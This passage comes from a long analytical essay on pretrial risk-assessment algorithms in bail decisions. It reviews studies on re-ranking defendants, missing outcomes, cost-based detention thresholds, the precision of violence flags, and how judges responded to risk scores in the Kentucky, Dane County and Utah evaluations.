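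The simulated court releases defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest. If it stops at the judges' own release rate of 73.6%, it has up to 24.7% fewer missed court dates than they did. If it continues until it has as many missed court dates as the judges, it jails up to 41.9% fewer people. The share jailed would fall from 26.4% to about 15.3%, or about 11 fewer people in every 100 cases.

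Those figures come from the 2018 journal version. The 2017 working paper gives 24.8% and 42.0% in its abstract and 24.7% and 41.8% in its introduction. The differences are too small to matter, but they explain why other writers quote slightly different numbers for the same study.

Re-ranking prevents about 2.8 missed court dates per 100 cases, and a rough calculation shows how wrong the estimates would have to be to erase this first gain. The judges jailed 26.4 people per 100 cases, so the simulated court can release at most that many people whose outcomes must be estimated. To erase the gain, those people would have to miss court at a rate at least 10.6 percentage points higher than similar people whom judges released, or about 21 points higher if the court released only half of them. A gap that large would require judges to be very good at spotting risks that do not appear in the records.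 The researchers got broadly similar results under what they call fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden risks.

The 41.9% figure depends more heavily on the estimates. Jailing 11 fewer people in every 100 cases means releasing at least 11 people whom judges jailed, and there is no record of how any of them would have behaved if released.

### How much the treatment of missing outcomes matters

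Imputation from similar defendants is one of several ways to handle defendants in jail. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) compared five of them for predicting failure to appear, using 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from January 2016 to June 2020. When judges had denied bail, only 0.01% of cases recorded a failure, usually because of an extreme event such as an escape or a death. When defendants had paid only part of their bail or none of it, 99.3% of cases recorded an appearance. The researchers treated these outcomes as unknown too, since most of those defendants were in jail.

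They trained three kinds of model with each treatment: logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many separate decision trees) and XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees. The table shows XGBoost's accuracy on the cases with known outcomes, on a scale from −100 to 100 where 0 is no better than guessing.

| Treatment of people with unknown outcomes | What it assumes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
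| Count them as having appeared | They would have come back if released | 10.61 |
| Count them as failures | They would all have missed court | 10.56 |
| Leave them out | They resemble the people released | 11.41 |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released people like them | The records include everything that influenced the judge | 11.45 |
| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released people | The measure of similarity is a good one | 10.99 |

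The first two assumptions contradict each other, yet the accuracy scores are almost identical, so a county that compared the two models on released defendants would have no reason to prefer either. But their predictions differed considerably. Across the study, changing how missing outcomes were treated moved the predicted probabilities more than changing the type of model did. The exception was the extra weighting in the fourth row, which made almost no difference compared with leaving people out.

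The treatment also changed which facts the model relied on. Nine facts, including the leading offense and the type of attorney, were among XGBoost's 15 most important under all five treatments. Another twelve were in the top 15 under only some treatments.

Despite this result, the New York gains might persist under another treatment. Steging and Zbiegień measured how far the predicted probabilities moved as a group. Their measure does not show how many defendants would change places in the ranking, which is what matters for re-ranking. If a treatment raised everyone's predicted risk by ten percentage points, they would count it as a large change, but a court that jails the riskiest quarter would still jail the same people. A court that jails everyone above a fixed probability would jail many more.

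Steging and Zbiegień suggest using the first two treatments as lower and upper bounds to test how sensitive a result is. A county could easily do this before adopting a score. If the same people rank as high risk under both assumptions, the missing outcomes matter little for its decisions. If the high-risk group changes a lot, the county would be jailing some people because of an assumption that nobody can check, including the defendant, who can't prove that he would have come to court if released.

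### The same simulation in 40 counties

Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban counties. In most of these counties, judges are supposed to consider public safety as well as flight risk, so they trained the model to predict either a missed court date or a new arrest, and the results count either one as "crime."

The gains were smaller than in New York. At the same release rate, re-ranking reduced failures by 18.8%, compared with 24.7%. At the same failure rate, it reduced the number of people jailed by 24.5%, compared with 41.9%. Judges again released people with very high predicted risk.

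The replication makes it less likely that the New York result came from a local peculiarity, such as the state's unusual rule about flight risk. But it also shows that the size of the gain varies, and a county that expects to cut its jail population by 40% is relying on the more favorable of the two estimates. The samples differ in the outcome, the years and the seriousness of the charges, so the gap has no single obvious cause.

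### Information that only the judge has

A judge sees things that are not recorded in any database, such as a visibly intoxicated defendant or the defendant's mother in the front row. If this information is useful, some of the judge's apparent mistakes are sound decisions that the researchers cannot recognize as such.

The lenient-judge test addresses part of this objection, because it counts only outcomes that occurred. In a second test, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. This model estimated how likely a judge was to release a defendant with a given record. They then simulated a court that released defendants in order of that likelihood, highest first.

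This "predicted judge" reproduces the judges' general habits but uses none of their knowledge about the individual in the courtroom. The real judges did much worse than the predicted judge, though they should have done better if that knowledge improved their decisions. The researchers concluded that whatever moved judges away from their usual practice in a particular case, perhaps their mood or the defendant's appearance, was mostly noise.

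The test compares averages, so some judges may use private information well. It shows that the judges on balance lost more than they gained by the way they used private information, but some of that information could still be useful. A judge who considered an employer's credible promise and ignored a defendant's nervousness might do better than both the model and the average judge.

### Goals other than the predicted outcome

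A judge may also care about outcomes that the forecast does not predict. A judge who worries mainly about violence might release someone who is harmless but likely to miss court, and jail someone who is dangerous but likely to appear. Both decisions would look like errors if they were evaluated only against a forecast of missed court dates.

Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether their gains made other outcomes worse. Re-ranking defendants by their risk of missing court also reduced every category of new crime, including violent crime, because people at risk of one tend to be at risk of the other. When they trained the model on murder, rape and robbery instead, it could cut arrests for those crimes by 57.3% without jailing more people. This is compatible with the low precision of violence flags, because a court that jails a quarter of its defendants can detain most of the few who would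 otherwise be arrested for such a crime, even though the great majority of the people it jails would not have been. The researchers also found that re-ranking could reduce racial disparities in jail while producing its other gains.

Cash bail also complicates the comparison. A judge who sets bail is predicting both the defendant's risk and whether he can pay. If the judge wrongly expects that he can pay, the defendant appears in the records as jailed even though the judge meant to release him. The simulation treats every outcome as either release or jail. The researchers report that other ways of handling bail changed the results little.

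Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, reexamined the New York decisions one judge at a time. Kleinberg and colleagues had pooled the judges, which in effect assumed that all judges have the same goals and equally good private information, and that their goals do not vary with the defendant's characteristics. Rambachan relaxed these assumptions.

Testing a judge's decisions still requires assumptions. Any pattern of decisions can be reasonable if a judge may value any feature of a defendant for its own sake, or if jailed defendants might have behaved in any way at all. Rambachan therefore assumed that certain facts, such as a history of missed court dates, matter to a judge only as evidence of risk. He then used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to put an upper limit on how often jailed defendants would have missed court.

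With those two restrictions, a judge's decisions can fail a clear test. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race, a judge releases some people with long records of missed hearings, and 45% of them miss court again. The same judge jails people with cleaner records, who would have missed court at most 30% of the time. No private information can justify that combination, because the people the judge chose to release did worse than the people in jail possibly could have. (These percentages are invented.)

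At least 20% of the New York judges failed the test, and the others may have made mistakes that it could not detect. The errors were concentrated among defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. Judges responded too little to the difference between these two groups, which fits the earlier finding that they released almost half of the riskiest 1%.

Rambachan then simulated replacing the judges who failed the test with an algorithm. The measure of success was a weighted average of the failure rate among released defendants and the share of defendants in jail, calculated for the worst case that the data allow. Replacing these judges' decisions only at the extremes of predicted risk never made this worst-case result worse and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing all of their decisions had mixed effects and made the result up to 25% worse under some weightings.

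This result is less favorable to full re-ranking than the New York simulation's, partly because a worst-case standard is harder to meet than an estimate based on similar defendants. In both studies, the judges' mistakes are easiest to find among defendants at the two ends of the risk scale. A county that wants a forecast's benefits with the least risk of making things worse would start with those defendants and leave the middle to its judges.

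### What judge assignment can reveal about a new policy

Comparing lenient and strict judges can also help predict the effect of a policy that no court has tried. Many studies that use these comparisons assume that judges all rank defendants in the same order and differ only in how many they release, so a lenient judge would also release anyone a strict judge releases. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, note that statistical tests often reject this assumption, and that evidence from panels on which several judges rule on the same case also contradicts it.

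Researchers can often do without the assumption that judges agree about whom to jail. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those 90 commit pretrial misconduct. If the other 10 were also released, between 0 and 10 of them would do so, so a policy of releasing everyone would lead to misconduct by between 18 and 28 of every 100 defendants. Because the court assigns cases almost at random, that range applies to every judge's defendants. Assuming that judges agree would not narrow it, because we already know that a person in jail cannot commit pretrial misconduct.

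Kolesár and colleagues applied a fuller version of this method to New York bail judges and got ranges narrow enough to be useful. The ranges suggest that the people judges now detain would, if released, have higher misconduct rates than the people judges already release. The judges' rankings therefore contain information about risk, even if a statistical forecast ranks defendants better.

A quota is harder to evaluate. The researchers considered a rule that would make the strictest 90% of judges release as many people as the most lenient 10% do. The data alone put no useful limit on how the additional people would behave, because the stricter judges might meet the quota by releasing only people whom no judge had ever released. To narrow the range of possible outcomes, the researchers had to assume a limit on how often judges disagree. They based that limit on data from judicial panels in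 São Paulo, Brazil, where judges may disagree more or less often than in New York.

When a court uses a forecast to jail more people, nobody has to predict which additional defendants a judge would choose. Researchers can calculate which of a lenient judge's released defendants the forecast would have flagged, and the records show what those defendants did after release. If the court instead uses the forecast to advise judges, the result is uncertain again because it depends on which recommendations they follow.

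The method also assumes that a judge affects a defendant's behavior only through the decision to release or jail. If lenient judges set different supervision terms or fees, those terms could cause some of the difference in outcomes. The method leaves out wider effects, such as a change in how many people commit crimes because they expect to be released afterward.

### Old data and full compliance

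The New York data end in 2013 and the national data in 2009. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a forecast on one period and tested it on a later one, and their conclusions held. That test covers drift over a few years but not changes since 2013, including the large fall in arrests, which may have altered the mix of people who reach a judge. A county that wants to estimate its own potential gain would have to repeat the analysis on recent local cases. It could use the lenient-judge test if it assigns cases to judges more or less at random and records which judge decided each one.

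Both simulations also assume that judges always follow the forecasts, although Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use them only as aids to judges. Later evidence suggests a large gap between potential and actual results. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes a comparison of judges' actual results with those an algorithm's recommendations would have produced at each judge's own release rate. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions, and about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

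## Where to draw the line between release and detention

A court that ranks defendants by risk still has to decide how far down the ranking to detain people. Kleinberg and colleagues left that choice open in their simulations because the trade-off between crime and jail depends on society's preferences. The usual way to choose is to compare the costs of detention with the harm it prevents.

### The formula

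Suppose p is the chance that a defendant will fail if released, H is the cost of one failure, C is the cost of detaining one person until the case ends, and e is the share of failures that detention prevents. Detaining the defendant prevents p × e failures on average, which saves p × e × H. The court should detain only if that saving exceeds C:

p × e × H > C, or equivalently p > C / (e × H)

The release line is C / (e × H), where C is the cost of detention, e is the share of failures that detention prevents, and H is the cost of a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that detention costs $15,000 and a failure costs $50,000. If detention prevents every failure, the line is 30%. Detaining a defendant with a 40% risk then saves $20,000 on average, more than it costs. If detention prevents only half of failures, the line rises to 60%. Detaining the same defendant would save $10,000 on average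 and cost $15,000, so the court should release him.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) derives the same rule for e = 1. It measures the cost of detention in crimes prevented, so the rule needs no dollar values, only the ratio of C to H. A court can therefore set its line by deciding the maximum number of people it would detain to prevent one failure, which is 3.3 for a line of 30%. The derivation assumes that all violent crimes are equally harmful and that detention costs the same for every defendant, and it leaves out long-term effects.

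Precision is the average risk of everyone detained, so it can meet the line even when the least risky of them falls below it. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, 30% of the detained people would have failed, but the least risky of them had only a 25% risk. If the line should be 30%, that court detains too many people even though its precision matches the line.

Most courts can also order supervision, and when supervision is worth using, it raises the risk level above which detention is the best choice. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) describes a judge who chooses among recognizance, supervision and detention by adding the cost of each order to the cost of the outcome that follows. If supervision costs $2,000 and prevents one failure in five, with the other figures unchanged and e equal to 1, supervision is best for defendants with a risk between 20% and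 32.5%, and detention is best above that range.

### When a better forecast changes the decision

A better ranking doesn't help a court that detains everyone or no one, because such a court doesn't use the ranking to choose. For other courts, the benefit depends on where they draw the line between release and detention. The table shows the effect of raising the forecast's AUC from 0.63 to 0.64 in the earlier example of a court with 100,000 cases and a base rate of 20%. The figures rest on the same bell-curve assumption as before and on the assumption that detention prevents every failure.

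| Share of defendants in jail | Extra failures prevented |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 5% | about 100 |
| 25% | 250 |
| 50% | about 260 |
| 75% | about 170 |
| 95% | about 40 |
| 100% | 0 |

The gain from a better forecast is largest where many defendants have risks close to the line, because a small change in the forecast can move them across it. If a forecast puts 100 defendants at exactly 30%, the line in the first example, releasing them all has the same expected cost as detaining them all, $1.5 million. If a better forecast separates them into 50 people with a 20% risk and 50 with a 40% risk, the court can release the first group at an expected cost of $500,000 and detain the second for $750,000, saving $250,000 in total.

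If the 100 people had started at 10% risk and the new forecast had split them into groups at 5% and 15%, the court would have released all of them anyway and saved nothing.

Errors close to the line cost little. If the line is 30%, releasing someone with a 31% risk loses $500 on average, while releasing someone with a 60% risk loses $15,000. This is another reason to start with the extremes of the risk scale, where the New York judges made their clearest mistakes.

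### What detention costs

The jail's spending is the easiest part of C to measure. Kleinberg and colleagues put the cost of jailing a person at about $30,000 a year, so the two-month average stay in New York City costs about $5,000. The rest of C falls mostly on the defendant and his family.

The best-known evidence on those losses comes from *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2016), which uses the near-random assignment of cases to strict and lenient bail judges and links court records to tax records. Its estimates describe marginal defendants, whom a strict judge would detain and a lenient one would release. These are the people a court considers when it moves its line.

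Detention made these defendants more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. Dobbie and colleagues think that jail weakens a defendant's position in plea negotiations. Detention also reduced missed court dates and new arrests before trial, but had no detectable effect on future crime overall. The 2018 journal version finds that detention lowered formal employment and the receipt of work- and tax-related benefits. A conviction makes it harder to find a formal job, which may explain part of that loss.

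The zero effect on future crime appears to combine two opposite effects. *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release*, a report on Bernalillo County, New Mexico, cites Dobbie and colleagues among the studies that found detention increased crime after the case ended, offsetting the crime it prevented while the case was open. It also lists family disruption and worse health among the costs of long detention.

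Newer research is less favorable to detention. DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque (2025), in *Locked up and awaiting trial*, studied people who spent at least a week in jail before trial in three jail systems in two states, and concluded that detention made outcomes worse instead of providing the safety used to justify it. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *The Benefits of Early Release from Pretrial Detention* reports work led by DeMichele in which longer detention raised the likelihood of any new arrest by 39% and of an arrest for a violent offense by 31%. These are relative increases, so a 20% chance of a new arrest would become about 28%.

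Dobbie and colleagues have the stronger design, since chance largely determined which judge a defendant faced. The 2025 study adjusts statistically for differences between people who stayed in jail and those who left, but judges may have acted on differences the adjustment missed. The two sets of results also measure different things. A person who leaves jail after a week can still miss court or commit a crime during the months before trial, so a short stay prevents few failures and may cause some.

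C should include the cost of later crimes that detention causes. If detention raises the chance of a later $50,000 crime by five percentage points, C rises by $2,500, from $15,000 to $17,500, and the line moves from 30% to 35%.

The extra guilty pleas are harder to value. A prosecutor might regard them as a benefit, because guilty people admit guilt sooner. A defense lawyer would point out that some people plead guilty to get home. Court records do not show which of the additional convictions were correct, so people who accept all of the study's findings can still disagree about whether to add the pleas to C or subtract them.

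C also varies from person to person. Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, warns that jail may do the most harm to high-risk defendants, and proposes tools that predict both risk and harm. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk. The first would lose a job and an apartment if detained, so C is $25,000. The second has less to lose, so C is $10,000. With H at $50,000 and e at 1, their lines are 50% and 20%, so the court would release the first and detain the second. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept the principle but note that individual costs are often difficult to estimate. The approach could also favor people who already have jobs and homes, which some courts would find hard to defend.

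### How people compare jail with crime

Dollar estimates leave out most of what makes jail bad. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson instead asked people to imagine both being jailed and being the victim of a crime, and to say, for example, how much time in jail would be as bad as a burglary. The median respondent equated one day in jail with a burglary, three days with a robbery and a month with an aggravated assault. The answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

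These answers imply a very high release line. If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, C equals H, and the line for a month's detention is 100% even if detention prevents every assault. Stevenson and Mayson compare this with a validation study of COMPAS in which the highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of a violent arrest within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one violent arrest. If a better forecast identified people with twice that risk, they would still be far below the line, so on these values a small gain in accuracy would not justify detaining anyone.

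Stevenson and Mayson argue that a court applying current law cannot give a defendant's welfare less weight than a victim's, because the law presumes defendants innocent and forbids punishing them before trial. The case for a discount is that the defendant probably did something to create the risk, and they concede that the intuition behind it is strong where the defendant has credibly threatened a particular person. Giving the defendant's losses half weight would halve C and therefore halve the line.

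If a court gave a defendant's suffering a tenth of the weight of a victim's, the risk needed to justify a month in jail would be 10%, still four times the risk in the COMPAS group. To justify jailing that group, the court would have to count a defendant's suffering at one-fortieth of a victim's. Few people would openly defend that ratio, although many courts may act on something close to it.

Mayson has also proposed a "parity principle", under which courts should require the same level of danger to detain a defendant as to detain someone who faces no charge (The Appeal, *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*). If a 3% risk of violence would not justify detaining a member of the public, it would not justify detaining a defendant either. The principle does not set a threshold, but it makes a low one difficult to defend.

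The survey is limited because its respondents answered hypothetical questions and the median does not reflect the views of people who fear crime much more than jail. It also leaves out the cost to taxpayers and the fear that crime creates among neighbors, although Stevenson and Mayson expect both detention and crime to have such effects on third parties. It does not address flight risk.

Many courts never state what level of risk justifies detention. A 2018 article by Mayson cites federal figures showing that nine out of ten detained felony defendants had bail set. Their release depended on whether they could pay, which is a poor measure of risk.

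### What a failure costs

H depends on which failure the forecast predicts. *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026), which used records of more than 15,000 felony defendants released in New Mexico, points out that many studies of new arrests count serious felonies and petty misdemeanors together. Suppose one predicted arrest in ten is for a crime that costs $300,000 and the rest are for crimes that cost $5,000. The average H is then $34,500, and with C at $15,000 the line is at a risk of about 43%. But a defendant whose likely offense is petty should never be detained on this ground, because the detention would cost more than the crime it prevented.

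The same reasoning applies to missed court dates. If a missed hearing costs the court and the other parties $1,000, the risk of missing court would have to exceed 1,500% to justify detention, which is impossible. Detention makes sense only for the few people whose absence would end the prosecution or delay it for years. A one-point gain in precision prevents 250 failures per 100,000 cases. Preventing them would be worth $12.5 million if each failure cost $50,000, but $250,000 if each were a missed hearing costing $1,000.

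This weakens the practical case for re-ranking in New York, where the law limited judges to flight risk and the main simulation predicted missed court dates. Re-ranking is still better than the judges' choices for any positive H, because it prevents more failures with the same number of people in jail, but that does not show that so many people should be in jail.

Imai and colleagues ran a similar analysis of the Dane County experiment, but varied the weights given to a failure and to an unnecessarily harsh order. For each pair of weights, they calculated how often cash bail was the better choice. A signature bond was better in the vast majority of cases unless a failure received much more weight than an unnecessarily harsh order. This held whichever order the score had recommended.

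### Rare violent crime

The argument for detention is strongest when the likely failure is violent, because H is then much larger than C. But p is small, and a model trained in the ordinary way may flag nobody.

DeMichele and co-authors (2026) tried to overcome this with neural networks, which pass a defendant's recorded facts through layers of adjustable weights. They tested four versions on data from a large southeastern county. Some versions counted the rare violent cases more heavily in training, and the researchers also adjusted the score at which a network flagged someone. These changes raised recall considerably. The best network flagged 57% of the people police later arrested for a violent crime, while the false positive rate stayed stable.

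Suppose a county releases 10,000 defendants and 3.7% of them are later arrested for violence, the rate among released defendants in New York. The network would flag 57% of those later arrested. Assume it also wrongly flags 20% of everyone else, a figure chosen for illustration. The second column shows the same network with its recall raised to 60%.

| | Recall of 57% | Recall of 60% |
|---|---|---|
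| People later arrested for violence | 370 | 370 |
| Correct flags | 211 | 222 |
| Wrong flags | 1,926 | 1,926 |
| People arrested without a flag | 159 | 148 |
| Precision | 9.9% | 10.3% |

Raising recall by three percentage points would add 11 correct flags and leave the 1,926 wrong flags unchanged. Lowering the false positive rate by one point, from 20% to 19%, would remove 96 wrong flags, because that rate applies to the 9,630 of the 10,000 people who are never arrested for violence.

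Whether the county should detain everyone with a flag depends on H. With C at $15,000 and e at 1, detaining the group pays off on average only if a violent crime costs more than about $152,000. Raising recall to 60% lowers that threshold to about $145,000, so the improvement changes the decision only for a county that puts the cost of a violent crime between those two amounts. A county that already detains the group would prevent 11 more arrests. A county that puts the cost at $100,000 should not detain the group under either network.

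DeMichele and co-authors reached a similar conclusion by estimating what detained people would have done if released. Detention might prevent some violence, but only by jailing many people who would not have been violent.

Flags already in use do no better, and their precision varies widely by place. *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* (2019), a New York Times opinion article by several researchers, notes that by the PSA's own prediction, 92% of the people it flags will not be arrested for violence. The Appeal collected local results. In Cook County, Illinois, 1% of flagged people who were out of jail were charged with a new violent crime, compared with 0.5% of unflagged people. In Kentucky, the rates were 3% for flagged people and 1% for all defendants, although the court system's training materials had said a flag meant 17 times the risk. New Jersey reported 14% for its highest-risk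 category. The last column shows how costly a violent crime must be for detention to break even, with C at $15,000 and e at 1.

| Source of the figure | Flagged people arrested for violence | People jailed per arrest prevented | Break-even cost of a violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook County | 1% | 100 | $1,500,000 |
| Kentucky | 3% | 33 | $500,000 |
| PSA's own prediction | 8% | 13 | $188,000 |
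| New Jersey | 14% | 7 | $107,000 |

The selective labels problem affects these rates. Judges in Cook County initially sent nearly all high-risk defendants to jail, and more than half of them stayed there until their cases ended, so those released may have been the safest. New Jersey released 96% of defendants, so its figure is a better guide to the whole group. Even in New Jersey, six of every seven people in the highest category were not arrested for violence.

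Pollanen considers whether flags could be more accurate than they appear, since the outcomes of detained people are missing. If detained people are more dangerous than released ones, the true base rate is higher than the observed rate, and a flag is more likely to be correct. But doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% only halves the required likelihood ratio, from 32 to about 16, still far above what current tools achieve. Pollanen also cites an estimate by Dobbie and colleagues that releasing marginal detainees raised violent crime by about half a percentage point. At that rate, a court would have to detain about 200 such people to prevent one violent crime.

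Better algorithms have not yet closed this gap. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2026), a systematic review, found AUCs from 0.50 to 0.98, but only 8% of the studies included a test on outside data and 82% had a high risk of bias. It concluded that current models have poor clinical utility. A county should be wary of a very high AUC from a small study.

Pollanen recommends that any report with a violence flag state how often such flags are correct, which is about one time in nine at typical rates. Pollanen also recommends that courts not rely on a flag for a high-confidence detention decision when fewer than 20% of such flags are correct. Federal judges in a survey that Pollanen cites put "clear and convincing evidence", the standard for federal detention, at about 75% certainty. Comparing that figure with a flag's accuracy is only an analogy, since courts do not express dangerousness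 as a probability, but a judge who assumed that violence flags are correct anywhere near 75% of the time would be badly misled.

A risk flag that is too weak to justify detention may still justify something cheaper, such as supervision. Suppose a violent crime costs $150,000, and a form of supervision costs $1,000 per person and prevents a tenth of violent arrests. Supervision is then worth its cost when the risk of a violent arrest is above 6.7%, while detention requires a risk above 10%. The flagged group in the 10,000-person example has a risk of 9.9%, so the calculation favors supervision over detention, provided that supervision does prevent the arrests. DeMichele and co-authors also favor supervision over money bail.

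## What judges do when they are given a risk score

Even a carefully chosen release line may change little, because in most places the score is only advice and the judge can reject it. The share of a forecast's gain that a court realizes in practice, c in the earlier formula, depends on how often the score changes a judge's ruling.

To find out how recommendations based on risk scores change judges' decisions, researchers need similar cases in which the judge had no score or had a different recommendation. The rate at which judges agree with recommendations does not measure this effect, because a judge who agrees with nine in ten might have made the same nine decisions without them.

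### Information, defaults and cover

A score can change a decision by informing the judge. A judge may underestimate how often people with a record like that of the 21-year-old accused of car theft are arrested again, and a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6 corrects that estimate. If scores affected decisions only in this way, printing a recommendation beside the score would have no effect, because the recommendation follows from the score.

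McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) suggest that a recommendation also works as a default that judges are reluctant to depart from. A judge who thinks a defendant is safe may still hesitate to overrule a high-risk assessment, because if police arrest that defendant a month later, the file will show that the judge had a warning.

A change in Kentucky made it possible to test this idea. Judges there already received each defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011, the state began adding a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The predictions stayed the same, so if recommendations only passed on information, judges should have carried on as before. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the share of these defendants who received an order without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about 50%.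 The comparison group was high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. A second test, which compared people just below and just above the risk cut-off before and after June 2011, gave a similar relative increase, though Albright puts this second figure at 30–40% in a version of the paper on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis website.

Albright argues that the recommendation shielded judges from some of the blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime, because the legislature had designed the policy. Judges may also have read the recommendation as an instruction, which would produce the same numbers. Either way, the state changed many bail orders without making its forecast more accurate.

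Stevenson and Doleac (2018) discuss the same reform, which Stevenson had studied using more than a million Kentucky cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and even that gain shrank over the following years as judges returned to their old habits. One likely reason releases rose so little is that many defendants who would have faced a low bail could have paid it, so dropping the bail saved them money but did not change whether they were released.

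Stevenson followed trends before and after the law, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the scores from the effects of anything else that changed at the time. Albright's comparison group deals with that problem better, but the data stop in 2013, so they cannot show whether the effect of the recommendations lasted.

### The Dane County trial

A randomized trial gives the cleanest test, and Dane County ran the first one of the PSA. A judicial officer called a commissioner presides over first appearances there. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. If the last digit was even, the clerk's office gave the commissioner a printout with the scores and the recommendation. If it was odd, the commissioner decided without them. Prosecutors could not see the pending numbers, so they could not steer cases into either group. The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end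 of 2019 and followed each for two years.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the commissioners moved modestly toward the recommendations. The table shows their orders for defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, which is also the 21-year-old's score.

| Order | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|
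| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

Because of the score, 13 in every 100 of these defendants did not get a signature bond they would otherwise have received, and most of those 13 got a low cash bail instead. Defendants with low scores tended to get milder orders. These changes seem to have canceled out, since about 75% of defendants in both groups received a signature bond in the first year's data, which Imai and colleagues analyzed. The commissioners therefore released about as many people with the score as without it but chose them somewhat differently, which is a mild form of re-ranking.

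Giving judges the score did not significantly change rearrests, arrests for violent offenses, missed court dates or days in jail. Over the full trial, 28% of defendants with a score and 27% of those without one were arrested again before their cases ended.

The first year's counts can be used to estimate how large an effect that result rules out. Police arrested 264 of the 943 defendants in the group without a score (28.0%) and 259 of the 948 in the group with one (27.3%). Allowing for chance, these counts are consistent with an effect anywhere from a fall of 4.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.4. If cases kept arriving at the first year's rate, the full trial had about 2,350 defendants in each group and a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. The results slightly favored the score in the first year and slightly went against it in the full trial, which is consistent with both differences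 being due to chance.

The trial is more informative about large effects. Re-ranking cut missed court dates by 24.7% in the New York simulation. A cut of that size in Dane County would have lowered the rate from 29% to about 22%, but the first-year data rule out a fall of more than about 3.6 percentage points. The trial does not contradict the simulation, because it tested a simpler score that commissioners could ignore, but it does show that a county cannot expect the simulated gain just from giving its judges a risk score.

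Griffin and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The PSA may have ranked Dane County's defendants poorly, since people with higher failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than others. Bail may also have had little effect on behavior, since the researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants respond to it. A third possibility is that the trial understates the score's influence, because the same commissioners handled both groups of cases and, after reading hundreds of printouts, may have begun to apply the PSA's reasoning to defendants who had no printout.

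### The Utah trial

The larger trial took place in the four Utah counties where judges rule from a file without a hearing. Each defendant was randomly assigned to have the PSA included in the file or left out, and stayed in the same group if arrested again. Imai and colleagues analyzed each person's first arrest, 9,855 cases in all. They knew the PSA's recommendation for both groups, but judges saw it in only one. The table gives each combination as a share of all cases in the group, with the last row calculated by subtraction.

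| PSA recommendation | Judge's order | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizance | Recognizance | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Recognizance | Cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Something stricter | Recognizance | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Something stricter | Cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Judges were much harsher than the recommendations, whether or not they saw them. When the recommendation was recognizance, judges ordered it in 20% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 28% after seeing it. The PSA therefore closed about a tenth of the gap between what judges were doing and full agreement with the recommendation. When the recommendation was stricter, seeing it made almost no difference.

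Overall, the share of defendants released on recognizance rose from 18.3% to 23.6%, far more than chance would explain. Across the four rows combined, about 16% of the group without the PSA and 17% of the group with it were rearrested within two years. The true difference could be anywhere from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 2.3 points.

The Utah data also hint that judges know something about risk that the score does not capture. Among defendants whom the PSA would have recommended for recognizance, judges working without it gave some recognizance and others cash bail. Police later rearrested 9.8% of the first group and 14.0% of the second, even though people with cash bail probably spent less time out of jail. The judges may have identified the riskier people, but cash bail may also have made rearrest more likely, for example by causing people to lose their jobs. The raw rates cannot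 distinguish between these explanations.

### Overrides that come from different goals

A judge may override a recommendation for three broad reasons. The judge may know something that the formula does not use, may care about something other than the outcome it predicts, or may be wrong about the risk. A better forecast helps only in the third case.

New York City illustrates the problem of different goals. Its release assessment estimates how likely a defendant is to return to court. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) compares the assessment's recommendations with what judges ordered from 2021 to 2023 and counts 251,917 arraignments.

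| Charge | Assessment recommended recognizance | Judge ordered recognizance |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 78% |

Judges were much less willing to release people charged with violent felonies than people charged with nonviolent felonies, even though the forecasts for the two groups were nearly the same. They were evidently responding to the seriousness of the charge. They may have feared a new violent crime, expected bad publicity or thought that the accused deserved jail. A more accurate forecast of who will come to court would not change a decision based on any of those concerns.

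*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, describes similar pressures on judges to get through heavy caseloads, protect the public, impose the least restrictive conditions and withstand public scrutiny. The judges cited scores selectively, to justify punitive orders. A researcher who counted how often orders matched scores in these courts would record compliance even in cases where the score had no influence.

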